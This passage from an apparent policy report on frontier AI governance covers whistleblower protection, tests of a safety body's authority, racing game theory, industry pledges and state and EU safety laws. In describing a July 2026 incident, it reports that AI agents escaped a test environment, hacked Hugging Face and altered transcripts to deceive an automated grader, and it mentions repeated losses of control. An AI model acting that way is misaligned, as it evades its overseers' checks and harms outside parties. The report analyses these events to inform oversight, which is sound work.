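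Some companies have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic promised a way for staff to report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and said that non-disparagement agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. The value of such a policy depends on who reads the reports. If an engineer believes that a manager switched off the monitoring of AI agents to meet a deadline, a report to that manager's boss may achieve nothing. It should go to a board committee that can demand the records. The policy also needs to cover serious risks that involve no breach of the law, because the law may not protect people who report them.

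Companies can also give departing employees a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After press reports, OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post by a critic of Anthropic, alleges that Anthropic also put hidden non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and withdrew them only after the criticism of OpenAI. A co-founder called the terms ambiguous, but former employees cited in the post say they were explicit.

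Ordinary share awards can have a similar effect without any secret agreement. If an engineer is due to receive $4 million in shares over four years, resigning after one year means giving up $3 million, and a scandal could reduce the value of the shares the engineer keeps. The temptation to stay quiet is probably greatest just before a listing and in the months after it, when staff often cannot sell yet. Letting staff sell earlier can make them more independent. OpenAI recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares, and employees who have already sold some can better afford to resign.

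A company that wants honest objections could pay its safety staff more in cash and less in shares. It could also promise that anyone who resigns over a documented safety concern keeps the next year's share award. The board committee, not the person's manager, should decide whether the concern qualifies.

### A checklist for real authority

A body that has never stopped anything may have had no reason to, so the company can test whether it is able to by running a drill. The company picks an internal model, asks the body to halt its use for a day without warning the team that runs it, and records how long the halt takes and who tries to prevent it. An outsider who can't arrange a drill can ask for documents that show how long a halt would take and who could prevent it.

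| Question | Real authority | Nominal authority |
|---|---|---|
| What can it stop? | A particular release or training run, by its own decision | Nothing, unless it first replaces directors or the chief executive |
| What happens if it hasn't decided? | The release waits | The release goes ahead |
| Who can remove its members? | People with no stake in the launch, who must publish their reasons | The executive whose launch it might delay |
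| What would its members lose from a delay? | Nothing | A bonus, or a large part of their wealth |
| What does it see? | Full test results, before staff use the model widely | A summary in the week of the launch |
| Who helps it? | Its own experts, lawyers and outside testers, with a separate budget | Staff who report to the managers it oversees |
| Does it have enough votes today? | It has filled its seats and can win a vote | A vacancy lets the chief executive break a tie |
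| Which questions can it raise? | Control, power, gains, consent and moral status, as well as present harms | Only the dangers on an existing list |
| Has it ever refused? | It can show a dated decision that managers opposed | It has approved everything, or only delays that managers had already chosen |
| Could others reverse its decision? | Overruling it takes months and a public vote | Investors and staff could undo it within a week |

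## Getting competitors to move together

A developer that delays a model while its competitors carry on can lose customers, staff and its lead. The public gains little, because the competitors' models are just as dangerous. If all the leading developers agreed to delay together, none would fall behind. But the agreement only helps if they keep it, and that depends on what each could gain by breaking it.

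### Two games that need different remedies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out this choice as a table of payoffs. The paper uses letters for the payoffs, and the numbers below are invented. Two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back until their safeguards are ready. Each payoff combines profit with the chance of disaster, and A's comes first in each pair.

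In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, and higher payoffs are better. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

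A penalty does help. Racing is always worth 2 more than holding back, so a fine worth 3 makes holding back the better choice in both columns. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine has to be worth more than 4.

In an assurance game, each developer prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Only one payoff has changed, and racing alone is now worth 4 instead of 8:

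| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 6p and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so A holds back if p is more than 50%. If each developer puts the probability at 40%, both race, although each would have kept an agreement if the other did. They need a way to check on each other rather than a fine.

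Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table applies each of them to the assurance game.

| Factor | Example change | Confidence A needs in B |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Inspectors report that B is holding back | Still 50%, but A is more likely to have it |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth 8 instead of 6 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0 | 33% |
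| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worth 1 instead of 2 | 33% |

Only two of these can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which requires joint restraint to be worth more than racing alone. Shared upside does this if it raises the value of joint restraint above 8, and low advantage does it if it lowers the value of racing alone below 6. Reducing exposure isn't enough. If holding back alone were worth 3, A would hold back when B raced but still race when B held back, so each would wait for the other to hold back.

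Executives' beliefs and values can also affect whether they prefer racing to restraint. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 6, while racing alone is worth 10 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. Racing alone is then worth less than joint restraint only if the chance of disaster is above 40%. If executives also count the harm to everyone else and put a disaster at −10, the threshold falls to 20%. Efforts to make developers care about the public could therefore remove the need for penalties, because developers would need only to trust each other to hold back.

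Askell and colleagues think repeated interaction helps too, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But they warn that very fast progress would make development more like a single round. Han and colleagues also added developers that start safely and then copy their competitor's last move to the race model described earlier, and this did not make the race any safer, probably because one large prize ends the race before retaliation can do the cheat much harm.

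### What the Seoul commitments achieved

Developers made something close to an industry-wide pause commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that 20 companies signed. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

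By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories to the Seoul summit's commitments had not published the safety framework they had promised. These included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), so the summit can have prompted at most nine of the twelve published frameworks. It probably sped up the other companies' work, since the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025.

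Competitors cannot easily tell whether a signatory is keeping its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and concluded that their vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or judge whether it has done it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

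Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 that reviewers for the AI Safety Index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which had been the strongest promise. All four are, or belong to, companies that signed in Seoul. Some of their new policies let them relax safeguards if a competitor does, as players in an assurance game do when trust is low.

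The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of an earlier set of voluntary promises, in which companies did best on labelling AI content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Labelling helps against faked images, a present harm that users notice. Weight security matters more as models become more dangerous, but customers can't see it.

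### An industry body without inspectors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes technical reports, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites one on capability assessments and a series on safety frameworks. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

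The Forum has no known power to inspect or punish its members, and experience in other industries suggests that this matters. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose sanctions. The Forum is closer to the chemical programme, since it can spread good methods among companies that want them but can't make racing less profitable.

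### The agreements of autumn 2026

Two more agreements soon followed. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its internal controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

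Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pass a different test, and its competitors learn little about whether it is holding back. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill that gap.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories:

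- Countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- Civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Only two developers signed in Seoul, Washington and Paris:

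| Developer | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No |

The Paris promises are useful. Developers agreed to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models and keep a way to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is responsible for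 large-scale damage.

*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gives no sanctions and no timetable. Without a timetable, nobody can say that a signatory is late. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The promises also mainly cover misuse and control, with little on how companies should share the gains from AGI or treat systems that might have moral status.

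### What the companies said about slowing down

The four biggest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went first, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was now speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face could have happened at any company. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

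Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him the same day. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. He pointed to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

These leaders asked for different things. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that in June he had asked the G7 for an international forum on testing standards. Most of the other conditions come from Amodei.

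| Condition or request | Who made it | Who could satisfy it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access of an employee | Amodei, and Altman agreed | Each company alone | Evaluators have started, with less access than promised |
| Common safety standards | Amodei and Hassabis | Developers, through a standards body or government | White House signatories have agreed to meet |
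| Limits on the pace of progress | Amodei | Developers in democratic countries, with government help | No joint limit known |
| Legal permission to coordinate | Amodei | The US government | No exemption known |
| An international forum on testing | Altman | Governments | The Paris Call promises a common framework, without a date |
| An agreement with China that each side can check | Amodei | The US and Chinese governments | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

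These statements are weak evidence of whether the companies would keep an agreement. In both games A does better when B holds back, so A has reason to call for joint restraint even if it plans to cheat. A leader may also want everyone to slow down while it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal.

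The companies' later actions are better evidence. The September statements can't have caused OpenAI's August pauses. Anthropic did bring in evaluators, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* Mowshowitz says that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. The clearest change in pace is Anthropic's announcement in November that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks, which it did without waiting for its competitors. So far the statements seem to have affected outsiders' access to these companies more than the companies' pace.

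A company could show that it means what it says by signing a promise that takes effect only when others sign too. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI could each agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor. The promise would take effect once all five had signed and admitted evaluators, and would lapse if the evaluators reported a breach. A company would lose nothing by signing early, because it would never have to hold back alone for longer than it took to discover the breach. A company that refused would have to explain why. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need to put down deposits that they would lose if they cheated.

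### Competition law and the cartel objection

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually raise prices. An agreement to delay new models could look much the same, and it is unclear whether enforcers would allow one, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. American courts may not accept the defence that racing is dangerous. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition on price would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem.

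Amodei wants the government to let companies coordinate despite these laws. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" shouldn't write the rules, The Times of Israel reports. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies could bear the burdens of such a scheme but newcomers could not.

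Both objections are serious, because who holds power over AGI is one of the questions companies have to answer. They apply most strongly to a broad exemption. A narrower one could cover only named safety measures, expire after a year and require companies to publish their agreements. Companies still could not discuss prices or customers. They can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, which is a sensible step before any meeting about the pace of development.

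### Checking on competitors

An agreement has to limit something the other side can check. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

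That is why Amodei's plan starts with evaluators inside the companies, but their independence is the weak point. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report a breach. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that one of its funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. A common fund would reduce both problems. Every member would pay into it, and a body that no single company controls would choose who inspects whom.

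### Developers and governments outside the agreement

One fast competitor outside an agreement can undo it, because the risk members take by delaying depends on their lead over that competitor. Companies with a six-month lead risk much less by delaying six weeks than six months, so they could begin with short delays and lengthen them as others join. If they waited for every developer to sign, the least cautious one could block the agreement.

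Governments make coordination harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and refused to back a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. In June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, KSAT reports. Such a ban makes it harder for other countries to test the models they are supposed to help regulate.

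The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two sides race for AI. In one outcome, each side would rather pause but fears that the other won't, as in the assurance game. In another, the leader pauses while the side behind races to catch up. The side behind stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but restricting its supply of chips does not make it stop. If the model is right, telling Beijing about near misses may do more to bring about an agreement than export controls. Amodei wants both, although export controls could make China less willing to agree.

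### Agreements that need less trust

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The next is testing models before release, then a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and the hardest is a broad slowdown or pause. The table adds two smaller agreements and applies the same ranking to companies.

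| Agreement | What a company loses if others cheat | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Some embarrassment | Evaluators compare the reports with internal records |
| Refuse narrow dangerous uses | A few customers | Outsiders try to misuse the public models |
| Run common tests before release | Days or weeks, and perhaps a bad headline | An outside body runs the tests |
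| Give notice of very large training runs | Some secrecy about its plans | Evaluators check the use of chips |
| Limit how fast AI improves itself | Part of its lead | Evaluators need access to research systems |
| Pause | Possibly its whole lead | Evaluators need access to every serious competitor |

Sharing incident reports is the best place for competitors to start. In OpenAI's July incident, agents communicated through a software repository that their separate test environments shared, and then altered transcripts to deceive the automated grader. A two-page report describing this would let every competitor look for the same weaknesses without learning how OpenAI trains its models. The same reporting system could also cover chatbots that encouraged self-harm, so it would help address present harms too.

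Even this agreement can turn into a small prisoner's dilemma, because each company would rather read its competitors' reports than write its own. A simple remedy is for the body that collects the reports to send them only to companies that file their own, and to suspend any company whose evaluators find an incident it left out.

Common tests let a company show that its safeguards work and stop competitors from choosing easier tests. But publishing exactly how capable each AI system is could make a close race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race suggests. The body that runs the tests could publish whether each company's safeguards passed and give detailed capability results only to governments and evaluators.

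Companies can also influence each other without any agreement. Amodei says he asks new Anthropic hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in it. Recruits can apply this pressure to any company that wants to hire them, including one that has refused to sign an agreement. Mowshowitz likes Amodei's idea but worries that some candidates may name a practice only to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence itself to set the example.

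## Using legal duties, liability and insurance

Agreements between developers are voluntary, but a developer has to follow the law wherever it does business. Governments can make it publish information, pay the people it harms, or buy insurance before it releases a model. So far the law has made present harms much more expensive for developers than severe future risks, largely because a present harm usually has a victim or a family who can sue.

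### Who can sue over present harms

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in one of the first wrongful-death suits against a chatbot maker. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones without disclosing the terms.

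The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that both OpenAI and Google face a growing number of such suits. By November 2026 at least eight states were also suing OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states say ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

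Close relatives can usually sue for wrongful death. They have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this contributed to the death. The company can argue that the person was already ill or got around its safeguards, but the family often has unusually good evidence because the chatbot's messages are on record. Juries generally decide the damages, and secret settlements make it hard for other companies to learn how much such cases usually cost. Meta's agreement to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety suggests how large the total can get.

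Some laws also set minimum damages. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. If 50,000 users each proved that a violation had injured them, the operator would owe at least $50 million.

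California has since passed further laws on children's use of companion chatbots (SB 1119) and on toys that contain chatbots (SB 867). Neither had taken effect by early October 2026, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What the law requires for severe risks

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, and the EU has a code of practice that helps developers comply with its AI Act. California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied much of it.

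*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, so the law covers some risks that arise before a release.

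The duty to follow a published framework makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment in February 2026 without breaking this part of the law, as long as it explained why.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
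|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same | Much the same | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
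| Outside checks | Company must describe its use of them | Company must describe its use of them | Annual audit from 2028 | Code generally expects outside evaluation of the riskiest models |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage severe risks | No section of its own | Protects staff who manage severe risks | General EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
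| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The changes brought it closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York also set up an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This power could matter more than the details of the current text, because the office can respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for new legislation.

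Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Senate-approved version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses whether the people responsible for safety have real power. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These rules would prevent some of the problems with outside checks described earlier, but an auditor whose contract comes up for renewal every year still has a reason to please the client. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

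The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support is better evidence that they would accept regulation than a general call for it, because the bill imposes specific duties on them. But the concession is modest, since they already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators.

The EU published its code for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the act, but has to show that it does in some other way. The code requires every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

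### What the law does for whistleblowers

California protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

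If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

However, an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a problem may not be a covered employee under SB 53. Other California law protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a serious danger may not break any law. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to a newspaper either. No section title in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions whistleblowers, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law.

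These protections probably don't cover an employee who believes that executives are planning to keep control of an automated research staff for themselves, unless the plan also creates a catastrophic risk as the law defines it or breaks some other law.

### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But it looks like the kind of event the law was written for.

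The definitions explain how that can happen. A company has to report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

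Nobody died or was injured in the attack. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind is the most open to dispute. The agents did deceive an automated grader, but someone would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law can therefore leave out near misses, which are the most useful events to learn about before a disaster.

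Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model if a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $100 million.

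OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A legislature could go further and require reports of any escape from a test environment, even if the agents are caught before they reach anyone else.

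### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The OpenAI Foundation is also a defendant.

According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted emails.

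OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a fair point about enforcement priorities, because Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

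The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. With two defendants, 80 losses of control would come to $400,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the attack as a violation, the penalties would come to $3.5 million. Misleading statements could cost far more, because courts can count each communication separately. In a 2022 case over pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

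Other parts of the suit could change OpenAI's priorities more than the fines would. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. A company can pay a fine without changing its conduct, but executives who ignore a court order risk being held in contempt.

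No penalty under SB 53 itself is publicly known. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group can't take this to court because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and, according to the National Law Review, the public has no right to sue over a developer's failure to comply.

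### What a fine means to a large developer

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The table compares the maximum fines with revenue of that size.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 11 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
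| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

If delaying a model by a month would cost a company $600 million in profit, a $1 million fine gives it almost no reason to wait. That fine would be only 0.2% of revenue for even the smallest developer that counts as large under SB 53. Fines for several violations would add up, but it would take hundreds of violations to make the delay worthwhile.

The state laws can still influence a company even if the fines are too small to matter much to it. Employees can cite a published framework in meetings, and a false statement about the framework can become evidence in a lawsuit with damages larger than the fines. States could simply improve these laws by setting the maximum fine as a share of revenue, as the EU does, so that it rises as companies grow.

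### Which questions the laws leave out

All four laws deal with misuse and loss of control. They do much less about the other questions in AGI ethics.

Illinois will require large AI developers to list their owners. A privately held company must name anyone who owns at least 5%, but a publicly traded company only has to name those who own at least 50%. These lists will show who owns a company, but not who may give orders to its automated researchers.

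SB 53 addresses the distribution of gains from AI by creating a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public. The plan goes ahead only if the legislature funds it, and the law does nothing for people who lose their wages.

None of the three state laws requires the public's consent to the risk. Under them, the public learns about some of the risk, although companies can redact trade secrets and the state keeps incident reports confidential. The laws don't mention the moral status of AI systems.

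The EU's code goes slightly further. Its examples for developers to consider when looking for systemic risks include threats to democratic processes, economic security and non-human welfare. But these aren't among the four risks that every signatory has to assess in full, so a company has wide discretion to decide that they don't apply.

The laws on severe risk also leave out most present harms. A biased hiring tool is very unlikely to cause a billion dollars of damage in one incident, so its victims have to use discrimination law instead.

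### What Congress might do

The United States has no federal law comparable to SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately.

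Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

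A standard that requires the government to prove imminent danger would be very hard to meet for AGI. Anthropic has found that it often can't tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, even with full access to the model, so a government lawyer would struggle to prove it. A better rule would require the developer to show that it has the risk under control before going ahead.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Developers reasonably object to following different rules in fifty states, but a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws would leave the public worse off than no federal law. Illinois offers a useful compromise by letting developers follow a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule has equivalent reporting duties and requires independent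 audits.

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under such a rule, a company that had published both documents could cause a disaster through carelessness and owe its victims nothing.

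### Why ordinary liability fails for catastrophes

Liability encourages precautions because a company knows it will have to pay for the harm it causes. This incentive fails if the harm is so large that nobody is left to sue or no court is left to hear the case. It also fails for smaller catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in Noema that compensation for a million deaths would also exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

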